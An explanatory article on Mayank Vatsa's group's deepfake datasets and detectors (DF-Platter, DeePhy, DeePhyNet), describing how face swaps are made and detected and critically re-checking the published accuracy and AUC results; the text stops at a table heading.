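# Mayank Vatsa's deepfake datasets and detection research: DF-Platter, DeePhy and ILLUSION

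## How face-swap deepfakes are made, detected and measured

A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip that a neural network has made or altered to pass for real. Much of the research on deepfake video deals with the face swap, which puts one person's face (the source) on another person in a video (the target). Researchers train programs called detectors to label a face, a frame or a whole clip as real or fake. This training requires large collections of both real and fake examples. Mayank Vatsa and Richa Singh, professors at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, have built several such collections with their students since 2022, most of them from videos of Indian people.

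### The group at IIT Jodhpur

Vatsa and Singh came to deepfakes from biometrics, the recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints and other bodily traits. Vatsa's staff profile, IIT Jodhpur's *Mayank Vatsa*, lists work on the standards of Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and on DigiYatra, a scheme for air travellers. Students are the first authors of the dataset papers, so the claims in them belong to the whole team. The deepfake work relevant here runs from 2021 to 2025:

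- an early motion-based detector and a study of ethnic bias: Mehra, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Digital Manipulation in Facial Images (Student Abstract)*
- a search tool for the sources of deepfakes on Twitter: Narayan, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *DeSI*
- a dataset of faces swapped several times in a row: Narayan, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *DeePhy*
- the full version of the motion-based detector, which the group also cites as a 2022 paper: Mehra, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Motion Magnified 3-D Residual-in-Dense Network for DeepFake Detection*
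- a dataset with several faces per frame and low-resolution video, from June 2023: Narayan, Agarwal and colleagues, in *DF-Platter*
- a larger dataset of repeated swaps, and a detector for them: Thakral, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *DeePhyNet*
- ILLUSION (2025), a dataset that covers many generators, media and languages

DeSI takes a text or an image as input and looks for the accounts behind deepfakes on Twitter. Narayan and colleagues report that it found every deepfake tweet and every source in a constrained test, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work on Twitter at large.

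The motion-based detector assumes that forged faces move in slightly wrong ways, because a program that draws a face frame by frame does little to keep the frames consistent. Mehra and colleagues therefore exaggerate the small changes in each pixel over time before a network examines the clip. They report that the full version averaged more than 93% accuracy on heavily compressed videos from FaceForensics++, a standard dataset from 2019.

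At a panel in New Delhi on 15 April 2024, Vatsa said the problem with deepfakes is the intent behind them rather than the technology. He also said that fact-checkers now "have to be dependent on technology to detect it", as quoted in BOOM's *Deepfake tech isn't bad, intent is the question, say experts*.

### Making a face swap

The videos in the group's face-swap datasets run at 25 frames a second for about 20 seconds, so each clip needs about 500 new faces. For each frame, the program finds the target's face, cuts it out, turns it upright and resizes it to a fixed size. A neural network then generates a face with the source's features and the target's pose, expression and lighting. The program rotates and stretches this new face to fit the frame and smooths the seam, leaving the target's body and background in place.

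Poisson blending is a common way to smooth the seam around the pasted face. It keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the face but makes the values along its border match the surrounding frame, so skin tone shifts gradually instead of abruptly at the edge.

The programs that do all this (generators, from here on) differ mainly in how they draw the face. FaceSwap, as Narayan and colleagues describe it in the DeePhy paper, has to be trained separately for each pair of people. It is an autoencoder, in which an encoder E compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers and a decoder D redraws the picture from them. Both people share one encoder, but each has their own decoder. Training pushes D_source(E(x)) as close as possible to x for every picture x of the source, and D_target(E(y)) to y for every picture y of the target. Because both faces pass through the same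 encoder, its numbers come to describe what they have in common, such as head angle or mouth opening, while each decoder learns one person's appearance. The swap is then D_source(E(y)), which is the source's face with the target's expression from frame y. This takes a lot of computation, and the group trained for eight hours per video on two machines with eight graphics processors each.

FSGAN avoids most of that training because its networks work on people who were not in their training data. It is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, so the networks that draw faces were trained to fool a second set of networks, the discriminators, which were trained to tell drawn faces from photographs. FSGAN divides the work among four networks. The first reenacts the source, redrawing the source's face in the target's pose and expression. The second marks out the region of the face in the frame,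 the third fills in whatever is missing from the redrawn face, and the fourth blends the result into the picture. The group still fine-tuned the reenactment network on each source video to get more realistic results.

FaceShifter, also a GAN, mixes the two faces at a deeper level, combining their local features in layers that set how much to take from each face in each region. This first stage tends to lose objects in front of the face, such as a hand or glasses. A second network restores them by comparing the original frame with the first stage's reconstruction of it, since differences between the two show where something has probably been lost. The group used pretrained FaceShifter weights without further training.

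The group gives conflicting accounts of how well FSGAN handles covered faces. In the DF-Platter paper, Narayan and colleagues say they chose it partly because it handles them well. In the DeePhy paper, the same six people describe it as not occlusion-aware and give this as one reason detectors recognise its output so easily.

The name FaceSwap is ambiguous because more than one program uses it. The DF-Platter paper links to a repository by Marek Kowalski. The DeePhy paper links to Kowalski's repository in its introduction but to a different one, deepfakes/faceswap, in its account of the methods. The submitted manuscript of *DeePhyNet*, by Thakral, Agarwal and colleagues, repeats both links and calls Kowalski's program "a classical computer graphics-based technique". Elsewhere, it credits FaceSwap to a 2017 neural method by Korshunova and colleagues. A classical graphics program has no encoder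 to train for eight hours, so the group probably used the autoencoder throughout. However, the DF-Platter paper links only to Kowalski's program, which doesn't fit the description.

Differences between face-swap methods matter when combining datasets. FaceForensics++ separates "FaceSwap" and "Deepfakes" into two categories, and a detector that has learned the traces of one may not recognise the other.

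### Training a detector

To train a detector, the group samples frames from its videos, crops out the faces with a face-detection network called DSFD, and labels each crop real or fake. DF-Platter uses ten frames from every fake video but all the frames from the real ones, because the fakes far outnumber the real videos. It also keeps the people in the training set out of the test set, since a detector could otherwise score well by memorizing faces.

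The detector outputs a number p between 0 and 1 for each crop, its estimate of the chance that the crop is fake. Training lowers a penalty, usually the binary cross-entropy that Thakral and colleagues use for their real-or-fake task:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a real face. A fake that gets p = 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, while one that gets p = 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized most. After training, a cut-off (normally 0.5) turns p into a label, and a majority vote over the frames labels the whole video.

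This procedure gives the network no definition of a forgery, so it learns whatever distinguishes the fake images from the real ones. If the fakes happen to be blurrier than the real videos, the network can rely on blur. This raises concerns about generalization, which is how well a detector works on generators, people or recording conditions absent from its training data.

The detectors that the group tested were designed to rely on more dependable clues. MesoNet is a small network that examines mid-level detail, coarser than pixel noise (which compression destroys) and finer than the face as a whole. The second of its two versions, MesoInception, applies filters of several sizes to each region at once. FWA (face warping artifacts) looks for the difference in sharpness between a face and its surroundings that arises when the generator stretches a fixed-size face to fit the frame. DSP-FWA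 does the same at several scales, which helps when faces vary in size.

Xception is a general image classifier that François Chollet published in 2017. Its filters process each channel of the image separately before combining them. It isn't based on a theory of forgery and learns its clues from the data alone. Capsule is designed to preserve spatial relations that ordinary networks lose when they summarise a region. It uses small groups of neurons, called capsules, to represent different parts or properties of the face, and a routing procedure gives more weight to capsule outputs that agree.

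Narayan and colleagues called these detectors state of the art in 2023, but MesoNet and FWA date from 2018, and DSP-FWA and Capsule from 2019. Their scores show how hard a dataset was for detectors of that period, but are a poor guide to how a current detector would perform on it. In *DeePhyNet*, the group added newer networks to the comparison, including ConvNeXt V2 from 2023. All of these detectors examine faces, whereas a more recent one, UNITE, also works on altered videos that contain no face, as Shaastra's *Believe it or not* explains.

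### Accuracy, AUC and compression

Accuracy is the share of items that a detector labels correctly. It depends heavily on the proportion of real and fake items in the test set. A detector that labels every item fake has an accuracy equal to the share of fakes, so any reported accuracy is best compared with this all-fake baseline.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random real item. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the ratio of real to fake items in the test set or on the cut-off for labelling an item fake.

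In an invented test set of 90 fakes and 10 real clips, a detector gives every clip a score between 0.6 and 0.9, almost at random. With the cut-off at 0.5, it labels all 100 clips fake and is 90% accurate. The AUC is the share of the 900 possible pairs of one fake and one real clip in which the fake has the higher score. If the fake scores higher in 468 pairs, the AUC is 468/900, or 0.52. Random scores would give about 0.5, so the detector can barely tell fakes from real clips despite its 90% accuracy. Accuracy can also be low when the AUC is high. If every fake scores 0.4 and every real clip 0.3, the AUC is a perfect 1, but the same cut-off labels every clip real and the accuracy is 10%.

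Compression makes detection harder because it discards fine detail, where many of the traces are. The group follows the FaceForensics++ convention of three compression levels. c0 is the video as it came from YouTube, c23 adds medium compression, and c40 adds heavy compression. Both c23 and c40 use the common H.264 format, and the higher number means a coarser picture. Narayan and colleagues in one place describe c0 as no compression, which can't be right, since YouTube compresses everything it serves. Resolution is the number of pixels in the frame and is separate from compression, so a 360p video has half the height of a 720p one at any compression level.

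### What earlier datasets lacked

The DF-Platter paper compares that dataset with ten earlier ones. These six, with the figures that Narayan and colleagues give, show where the group saw room:

| Dataset | Real videos | Fake videos | Generators | Multi-face fakes | Fakes made from low-resolution video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 | no | no |
| Celeb-DF | 590 | 5,639 | 1 | no | no |
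| DFDC | 23,654 | 104,500 | 8 | no | no |
| KoDF | 62,166 | 175,776 | 6 | no | no |
| DeepfakeTIMIT | 640 | 320 | 2 | no | yes |
| OpenForensics | 45,473 (images) | 70,325 (images) | 1 | yes | no |

DFDC, made for the Deepfake Detection Challenge, and KoDF, a Korean collection, are both very large, but Vatsa's group objects that their makers filmed people in controlled settings, with little variety in lighting, pose or background.

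OpenForensics already included several fakes in one frame, but it consists of still images from a single generator. The small DeepfakeTIMIT dataset already included low-resolution fakes. Elsewhere, researchers who wanted low-resolution fakes shrank high-resolution ones. Vatsa's group objects that a generator leaves different traces when it works on low-resolution video from the start, so shrunken fakes are the wrong data for training detectors.

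The group also found too few Indian faces in the existing data. Its evidence that this harms detection comes from the 2021 student abstract and is thin. Mehra and colleagues trained three networks on mixtures of Indian and Caucasian faces, with roughly 110 real and 110 fake videos of each, and measured the gap between each network's results on the two groups. The gaps were 9 to 20 percentage points for networks trained only on Indian faces, and 0.6, 3 and 11 points for those trained only on Caucasian faces, the case that resembles the existing datasets. Mehra and colleagues conclude that the bias fades once the smaller group reaches about 30% of the larger. Yet one network, DenseNet, had a gap of 14 points when trained on half as many Indian as Caucasian faces, which was larger than its gap when trained on no Indian faces. With so few videos, differences of that size may well be due to chance.

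Someone can run a finished deepfake through a second generator and then a third, but Narayan and colleagues found no earlier dataset that contained videos with such repeated swaps. It is less clear how often people do this outside the laboratory. Thakral and colleagues describe it as frequent on Instagram, but the two references they give for this are web pages about AI and virtual influencers.

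## DF-Platter: several faces, covered faces and low resolution

Of DF-Platter's 133,260 clips, 764 are real videos from YouTube and the rest are face swaps. The 454 people in the dataset are of Indian ethnicity. Narayan and colleagues built it to test whether detectors can spot fakes when part of the face is covered, when one frame holds several fake faces, and when the video is low-resolution or heavily compressed.

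### Building the three sets

| Set | Real videos | Fake videos | People in frame | Whose face goes in | Generators | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 602 | 130,696 | 1 | someone from another video | FSGAN, FaceShifter | training and testing |
| B | 100 | 900 | 2 to 5 | someone else in the same video | FSGAN, FaceShifter, FaceSwap | testing |
| C | 62 | 900 | 2 to 5 | an Indian celebrity | FSGAN, FaceShifter, FaceSwap | testing |

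The group downloaded each recording twice, at 720p and at 360p, so Set A's 602 real videos come from 301 recordings, of 151 men and 150 women. Set A has about 217 fakes for every real video. Set B is built from 50 recordings and Set C from 31. The dataset is large but has few real faces and backgrounds, and a detector trained on Set A learns what real video looks like from footage of 130 people.

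Set A has no FaceSwap videos, probably because they took too long to generate. Narayan and colleagues report in their supplement that a FaceSwap video took about 30 minutes even with 16 graphics processors working in parallel, compared with 0.8 minutes for FSGAN and 1.25 for FaceShifter. Set A has 65,348 fakes from each of its two generators. Making the same number with FaceSwap would have taken more than three and a half years, while the whole dataset took 116 days.

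For the low-resolution half, the group ran the generators on the 360p downloads instead of shrinking the finished 720p fakes. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs the whole frame, including the seam around the face. A generator that works on 360p video starts from a much smaller face and pastes its result straight into the small frame, so no later shrinking softens the traces it leaves. Someone who makes a deepfake from a low-quality clip would also produce a fake of this kind.

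Each person in Set A has labels for gender, apparent age, skin tone and whatever covers the face. A program assigned skin tone on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale and a person checked it. About half the people look 18 to 30, and fewer than 7% look over 55. The eight kinds of covering include spectacles, microphones, headwear, beards, moustaches and stubble. Around 90% of the men have a beard or moustache, so facial hair is the only covering on many of the faces labelled as covered.

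An institutional ethics committee approved the work, and the data is available only to academic institutions for research. Narayan and colleagues argue that taking the videos from YouTube is fair use because the clips are short and the purpose is not commercial. That argument concerns the owners of the videos, and the paper does not mention asking the people who appear in them for permission to swap their faces.

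### How realistic the fakes are

Narayan and colleagues describe the fakes as challenging because they are high in quality, and cite a score called BRISQUE. It measures how brightness varies between neighbouring pixels, compares the pattern with what is normal in undistorted photographs, and turns the difference into a number from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). Blur, noise and blocky compression all raise the score. The calculation includes nothing specific to faces, so a sharp picture of a badly fitted face can score better than a grainy but genuine phone video.

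DF-Platter's overall BRISQUE score is 43.25, the average of the two halves of Set A (42.69 and 43.80). The multi-face fakes score worse, at 52.46 for Set B and 51.66 for Set C. These figures are for the 720p videos. In the supplement, the uncompressed 360p fakes score 33.03, about ten points better than the overall score. BRISQUE doesn't measure believability, so this doesn't make the low-resolution fakes the most convincing in the dataset. Without a separate score for the real videos, we can't tell how much of the distortion came from the generators and how much from YouTube.

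The group's other, more relevant evidence is a test in which 28 people with experience in computer vision labelled 200 samples as real or fake. They got 59.94% right, with an average confidence of 3.9 out of 5. How good that score is depends on the share of fakes in the sample, which Narayan and colleagues don't give. If half the samples were real, the participants did ten percentage points better than chance. If the samples mirrored the whole dataset, more than 99% were fake, and the participants took about two in five fakes for real. Either way, they made many mistakes and were fairly confident in their answers. But without the same test on another dataset, the result can't show that DF-Platter is more realistic than its predecessors.

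Some of the multi-face fakes have visible flaws. For *Seeing Through Deepfakes*, Hu, Fan and Sim (2025) had four students look through 2,000 videos and images from DF-Platter and two other multi-face collections and note the clues that revealed the fakes. Jumps in motion between frames made up 34.2% of the clues, mismatches between faces in sharpness, colour or lighting 31.5%, and odd gaze 25%. These percentages are for all three collections combined, so the figures for DF-Platter alone are unknown.

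### Accuracy and AUC in the benchmark

The group trained six detectors on Set A, three times each with different training and validation splits, and averaged the results. These are the scores for uncompressed (c0) 720p video:

| Detector | Set A accuracy | Set A AUC | Set B AUC per face | Set C AUC per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | 84.90% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| MesoInception | 86.62% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
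| FWA | 82.47% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Xception | 84.76% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| DSP-FWA | 91.92% | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Capsule | 92.70% | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

In Set A's test data, 330,360 of the 415,495 frames are fake, so labelling every frame fake would be 79.5% accurate. FWA's accuracy is three percentage points higher than that, and Capsule's is 13 points higher. But Capsule's AUC is 0.83, which means that when it compares a random real frame with a random fake one, it rates the real frame as more likely to be fake about one time in six. Compression lowers that AUC to 0.74 at c23 and 0.68 at c40.

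On Set B, most detectors perform close to chance. DSP-FWA's average of 0.42 is weak evidence that it does worse than chance, because its three runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.26).

For the multi-face sets, Narayan and colleagues also measure accuracy in three ways. Face-level accuracy scores each face separately. Frame-level accuracy counts a frame as correct only if the detector gets every face in it right. Video-level accuracy uses the majority label of the frames. The frame-level measure is by far the strictest. If a detector is right about 85% of faces and its errors are independent, it gets every face in a three-face frame right only 61% of the time (0.85³), so the counting rule alone can cause a drop from 85% to 61%. In practice, faces in the same frame share lighting and compression, so errors tend to occur together and the drop is usually smaller.

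In video accuracy on Sets B and C, every detector in the table does worse than labelling every video fake. That baseline would score 90% on Set B, where 450 of the 500 test videos are fake, and 93.6% on Set C, where 450 of 481 are. The best detectors score 80.41% on Set B (Xception) and 78.72% on Set C (FWA).

One detector in the supplement behaves exactly like the baseline of calling everything fake. When the group trained DSP-FWA on uncompressed 360p video, the training evidently failed, because the AUC is 0.5000 on every test. Its accuracy on the frames of Set A is 79.50%, the same as the baseline's. On the videos of Sets B and C, however, it scores 99.78%, where the baseline should score 90% and 93.6%. That figure is 450/451, and the supplement's other video accuracies also correspond to whole numbers of videos only if the total is 451. The scoring seems to have counted the 450 fakes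 and a single real item, perhaps because a script pooled all the real frames into one video. If so, video accuracy on these sets depends almost entirely on how many fakes a detector flags, and false alarms barely affect it.

This explains an odd result for Xception. When the group trained it on 720p video and tested it on 360p, its video accuracy on Set B rose from 80.41% to 89.95%, while its AUC per face fell from 0.56 to 0.53. On Set C, accuracy rose from 78.12% to 89.65% and AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.56. A detector that could no longer tell real faces from fake ones and called nearly everything fake would produce these numbers. The failed DSP-FWA also has higher per-face and per-frame accuracy on Sets B and C than all six detectors in the main benchmark.

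Accuracy and AUC can disagree in this way on other data too. Of the three detectors tested in *DFD-Lab* (2026), the one with the highest AUC (0.538) had the lowest accuracy (60.1%).

### More faces or an unfamiliar generator

Narayan and colleagues conclude that detectors do worse when a video contains several fake faces. But Sets B and C differ from Set A in more than the number of faces, because a third of their fakes come from FaceSwap, a generator the detectors weren't trained on. The group didn't test single-face FaceSwap fakes or report separate scores for each generator.

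The published numbers allow a rough check. If Capsule had kept its AUC of 0.83 on the FSGAN and FaceShifter fakes and done no better than chance on the FaceSwap ones, its overall AUC would have been two thirds of 0.83 plus one third of 0.5, or 0.72. Its AUC on Set C was 0.81, so neither the extra faces nor the new generator seems to have hurt it much. Its AUC on Set B was 0.64, which is lower than chance performance on FaceSwap would explain.

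Something about Set B in particular makes it hard. One possible reason is that its faces are swapped within a single video, so the same camera filmed the source and target in the same light, leaving fewer mismatches around the pasted face. The labelling may be another reason. The failed DSP-FWA detector labelled every face fake and still got exactly 90.00% of Set B's frames right, which means it classified all 4,500 fake frames correctly. Under the strict frame rule, that can happen only if no face scored in those frames had the label "real". Yet by the group's description, a video shows up to five people, of whom at most three have a swapped face. The scoring therefore either left out the untouched faces or counted them as fakes. If it counted them as fakes, a detector would lose points for correctly labelling a real face, and even a perfect one would get a poor AUC. The same detector got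 only 74.38% of frames right on Set C, so the untouched faces probably did count as real there.

### Low resolution as a training problem

The abstract of the DF-Platter paper reports a significant drop in performance on low-resolution deepfakes. The drop is real, but the main benchmark only includes detectors trained on 720p video and tested on 360p. The supplement has the missing combinations, here for Capsule on uncompressed video:

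| Trained on | Tested on | Set A AUC | Set B AUC per face | Set C AUC per face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720p | 720p | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 720p | 360p | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 360p | 360p | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 360p | 720p | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Capsule detects 360p fakes as well as 720p ones when trained on them, so its fall to 0.64 comes from the mismatch between training and test resolutions. On Set A at 360p, MesoNet and Xception lost some AUC even when trained at that resolution (both fell to 0.59), while FWA's AUC rose considerably.

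More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that a Capsule trained on small videos did at least as well on large ones as a Capsule trained on large ones. On Set A, the other four detectors whose training worked show the same pattern. The gap is wider with c40 compression. On 720p video from Set A, Capsule scored 0.79 after training on uncompressed 360p video and 0.68 after training on c40 video at 720p. The 360p-trained results come from single runs, and some of the smaller gains are within the usual variation between runs. Still, this is decent evidence that the low-resolution fakes are useful training data. The benefit doesn't show in accuracy, because the 360p-trained Capsule gets only 85.18% of Set A's 720p frames right at the standard cut-off, despite its better ranking.

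The group didn't test whether training on fakes made at 360p is better for detecting low-resolution fakes than training on fakes shrunk to that size. Its closest experiment compared a Capsule detector trained on uncompressed 360p fakes with one trained on heavily compressed 720p fakes. On uncompressed 360p test videos, the detector trained on 360p fakes got 93.10% right and the other got 84.42%. This doesn't answer the question, because compressing a video is not the same as shrinking it. A fair comparison would train one detector on fakes made at 360p and another on 720p fakes reduced to 360p, then test both on low-resolution fakes.

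### Covered faces

Narayan and colleagues' "occluded deepfakes" protocol tests detectors on the whole test portion of Set A, which includes both covered and uncovered faces. They take the AUCs of 0.55 to 0.83 across the three compression levels as a sign that detectors do poorly on covered faces, but neither the paper nor the supplement compares the two groups. The low scores could just as well come from the generators, the compression or the training. The labels would make the comparison easy, as long as it separated hands, microphones and dark glasses from beards.

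### Results from other groups

Other researchers have since got much higher scores on DF-Platter. *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection* (2023) includes a test of plain Xception on part of Set A, with the FSGAN fakes only, at c23 compression, and with no person appearing in both the training and test data. The model reached 98.54% accuracy and an AUC of 0.9993, compared with 84.22% and 0.59 for Narayan and colleagues' own Xception at the same compression.

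Their test also included FaceShifter fakes, but this can't easily explain the whole difference. Half of Set A's fakes come from FSGAN, so a detector that recognised those almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the FaceShifter half would still have an AUC of about 0.75. The choice of face detector, the image size or the training procedure must also have mattered, unless training on both generators at once somehow made Xception much worse at detecting FSGAN fakes. Set A's low benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that its fakes are hard to detect. The same experiment used the dataset's labels to compare Xception's false alarm rates for men and women, which differed by 3.7 percentage points. A training method that gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors cut the gap to 1.95 points.

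Baxavanakis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Do DeepFake Attribution Models Generalize?*, trained five networks on Set A to identify which generator made a fake, a task called model attribution. On Set A's test videos, the networks correctly identified 98.8% to 99.9% of FSGAN fakes. They did equally well on FSGAN fakes from the FakeAVCeleb dataset, but identified only 63% to 69% of those from the ForgeryNet dataset.

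FaceShifter was harder to recognise across datasets. Networks trained on Set A recognised it in 42% to 50% of ForgeryNet's FaceShifter fakes and 15% to 34% of those in FaceForensics++. Networks trained on FaceForensics++ recognised it in only 5% to 15% of ForgeryNet's. Baxavanakis and colleagues attribute the difference to the better quality of newer datasets such as DF-Platter. The number of training videos may also explain it, since Set A has 65,348 FaceShifter videos and FaceForensics++ has 1,000.

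The newest scores on the multi-face videos come from HICOM, a detector that Hu and colleagues built around the clues their volunteers had used. It checks where people look, whether faces move consistently with the scene and match each other in appearance, and whether each face fits the apparent age and gender of its body. After training on DF-Platter, it classified 97.2% of faces correctly, with an AUC of 0.984, and classified every face correctly in 93.5% of frames. The comparison table in *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (2026) still gives HICOM's result for DF-Platter.

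These scores are not comparable with those from the original benchmark. Hu and colleagues describe DF-Platter as having two to five faces per video, which fits only Sets B and C. Narayan and colleagues had reserved those sets for testing. Detectors trained on the multi-face videos have an easier task, particularly because the two sets come from at most 81 recordings. Even TALL, a detector designed for single faces, reached an AUC of 0.969 per face under these conditions.

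The advantage largely disappeared on fakes from other sources. Hu and colleagues took the detectors they had trained on DF-Platter and tested them on ManualFake, a set of multi-face fakes that had passed through social networks. HICOM's accuracy fell to 70.7% per face and 66.3% per frame. When trained on FFIW, an older multi-face dataset, HICOM scored 72.8% and 70.9%. Seven of the other eight detectors also labelled more ManualFake faces correctly after training on FFIW than on DF-Platter.

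## DeePhy and DeePhyNet: faces swapped several times

A video in DeePhy, which the group released the year before DF-Platter, may go through two or three generators in a row, whereas each fake face in DF-Platter comes from only one. Narayan and colleagues call the order of those generators the video's deepfake phylogeny. They borrowed the term from image phylogeny, which studies how copies of a picture descend from one another.

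### One video through three swaps

In a video of a woman giving a speech, for example, FSGAN replaces her face with person A's. FaceSwap then uses this fake as its target video and puts person B's face over A's, and FaceShifter puts person C's face over B's. Viewers see C's face on the speaker's body, with an expression that three programs have copied in turn. The phylogeny of this video is FSGAN–FaceSwap–FaceShifter.

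A network has little evidence from which to recover this order, because each generator draws a new face over the last one. FSGAN's traces probably survive only in small errors of pose or lighting that the later programs copied, or in a strip of skin that their faces did not cover.

Narayan and colleagues propose several uses for knowing the order. It would reveal an image's history and let the makers of a generator claim credit or spot illegal use. Police could look for repeat offenders and, once they knew the generator, might use a decoder network to recover the identity of the source. The policing uses are the least convincing. Anyone can download these programs, so many people could produce the same sequence. Judging by its title, the work the group cites on recovering the source is about reconstructing the generator.

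### DeePhy's videos and tasks

DeePhy has 100 real YouTube videos and 5,040 fakes, with 280 fakes for each of 18 sequences. Three of the sequences are single swaps, nine are double and six are triple. The doubles cover every combination, including the same generator twice. The triples cover only six of the 27 possible sequences, those in which each generator appears once. This makes the triples easier to identify, because a network that detects three swaps and identifies the last two generators can get the first by elimination, without finding any trace of the first swap.

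The group set three tasks, which differ in what counts as a correct answer:

| Task | Answer for FSGAN, then FaceSwap | Answer for FaceSwap, then FSGAN | Score without looking at the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | fake | fake | 57.7% (always "real") |
| Attribution | FSGAN and FaceSwap | FSGAN and FaceSwap | about 33% (always all three generators) |
| Sequence | FSGAN–FaceSwap | FaceSwap–FSGAN | 5.6% (a guess among 18) |

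For attribution, the network predicts separately whether each generator was used, and the prediction counts as correct only if the full set is right. For the sequence task, each of the 18 orders is a separate class, so a prediction with two of three steps right counts as wrong.

### The 2022 results

Narayan and colleagues trained the same six detectors as in the DF-Platter benchmark on about half of the data and tested them on different people in the other half. All of these scores count single frames:

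| Detector | Detection | Attribution | Sequence | Sequence after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MesoNet | 84.85% | 73.18% | 45.15% | 48.96% |
| MesoInception | 85.76% | 75.87% | 49.86% | 48.92% |
| FWA | 82.94% | 82.78% | 54.04% | 49.16% |
| Xception | 83.77% | 81.48% | 50.77% | 49.61% |
| DSP-FWA | 88.13% | 88.77% | 60.65% | 69.38% |
| Capsule | 88.89% | 90.86% | 62.87% | 60.15% |

For the last column, the group first trained the networks on single swaps made from other datasets. The FaceSwap and FaceShifter examples came from FaceForensics++, and the group made the FSGAN ones from Celeb-DF videos. This extra training helped DSP-FWA a lot but made Capsule and FWA worse, perhaps partly because FaceForensics++ and DeePhy used different programs called FaceSwap. The paper's text gives 62.87% as the best sequence score, but its table has 69.38%.

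Narayan and colleagues report that the order of the swaps gets harder to predict as their number increases. The pre-trained DSP-FWA averages 82% on single-swap sequences, 75% on double-swap sequences and 55% on triple-swap sequences. Capsule without pre-training does not decline steadily, averaging 64%, 68% and 61%.

Narayan and colleagues seem to have misread their detection scores. According to the paper, Capsule classified 99.89% of the real frames correctly but only 79.26% of the fake ones. The group concludes from such figures that existing models can't detect phylogenetic deepfakes. But the test set had 31,694 real and 23,280 fake frames, so those rates would give an overall accuracy of 91.15%, not the 88.89% the paper reports.

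The numbers fit if the two columns show precision: the share of frames a detector labelled real that were real, and the share it labelled fake that were fake. On this reading, Capsule missed about 28 of the 23,280 fake frames and wrongly flagged about 6,080 of the real ones, or 19%. The same calculation reproduces the overall accuracy of all six detectors to within rounding. It also implies that they missed 0.1% to 2.3% of the fake frames and flagged 19% to 29% of the real ones.

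That reverses the paper's conclusion. Five out of six fakes in DeePhy went through more than one swap, and the detectors caught nearly all of them, but their weakness was flagging real videos as fake.

### DeePhyV2 and the Roop question

For DeePhyV2, Thakral and colleagues added a fourth generator, Roop, which brought the dataset to 8,960 fakes and 32 sequences. The dataset still has 280 fakes per sequence and 100 real videos. The sequences cover all four single swaps and all 16 doubles, but only 12 of the 64 possible triples.

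Thakral and colleagues describe Roop as based on diffusion, a method that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps, but Roop's documentation doesn't support this. Its README, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *Roop*, says the software can swap a face using one photo and no training. It credits the models to the InsightFace project and never mentions diffusion. The installation notes for the developer's plug-in, *sd webui roop*, tell users to download a model called inswapper_128 if it is missing.

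InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025) calls Roop one of the first easy-to-use programs built on that model, and describes the model as an encoder-decoder that works on faces of 128 by 128 pixels. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) classifies the model as a GAN. DeePhyV2 therefore probably contains no diffusion fakes, and results on it don't show how well a detector would identify them. Roop's small faces may also be easy to detect, because the program must enlarge them to fit a 720p frame.

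The repeated swaps visibly damage the videos. On BRISQUE, where a higher score means more distortion, the fakes average 44.39 after one swap, 48.94 after two and 51.52 after three. A network may be able to use this general loss of quality to estimate how many swaps a video has been through, even if it can't recognise the earlier generators.

### How DeePhyNet works

Most of the older detectors judge each frame separately. DeePhyNet looks at a series of frames and makes one prediction from all of them:

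1. The program takes 450 evenly spaced frames from a video, finds the faces and divides the frames into nine packets of 50.
2. ConvNeXt V2, a general image network, turns each face into 768 numbers that describe its appearance.
3. A temporal convolution network compares these numbers across frames and reduces them to 128 features. Each of its eight blocks looks at seven points in time. In the first block these are neighbouring frames, in the second every other frame, in the third every fourth, and so on. By the fourth block, the network's view spans 1 + 6 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 91 frames, more than the whole packet.
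4. A smaller temporal network squeezes the 128 features into one number per frame. Four layers of sinc filters then look for regular patterns in this series of 50 numbers.
5. A classifier combines the 128 temporal features with the four filter outputs and chooses a label.

A sinc filter keeps the part of a signal that varies at rates between two limits, a and b, and suppresses the rest. Its standard form is

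g(t) = 2b · sinc(2πbt) − 2a · sinc(2πat), where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x.

An ordinary filter has to learn a separate weight for every point in time, while this one has to learn only a and b.

Thakral and colleagues justify the filters by citing earlier research on GAN fingerprints, which found that generators leave distinct traces in frequency space. Those traces were patterns across the pixels of an image, whereas DeePhyNet's filters receive one number per frame and measure how it changes over time. The filters may still be useful, but the earlier findings are weak support for them.

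The group trained the network separately for each task. To measure what each part contributes, it tested three versions on the sequence task. ConvNeXt V2 alone scored 81.48%, adding the temporal network raised this to 88.12%, and adding the sinc filters raised it to 90.54%. (The main results give 90.93% for the full network, perhaps from another run.)

The temporal network's 6.6-point gain is hard to interpret, because the first version's score is identical to that of the ConvNeXt V2 baseline, which votes over ten frames. The full DeePhyNet uses 50 frames without voting, so some of the gain may come from the extra frames or the different way of combining them.

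Frame spacing also differs between training and testing. A training packet covers about two seconds of nearly consecutive frames, while in testing the program takes 50 frames spread over the whole video, almost half a second apart. Flicker between neighbouring frames is one clue that a temporal network could learn in training, but the test frames are too far apart to show it.

### DeePhyNet's scores

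The comparison includes two newer image networks, Swin and MobileViT, which use transformers to relate distant parts of a face to each other. These are the scores per video:

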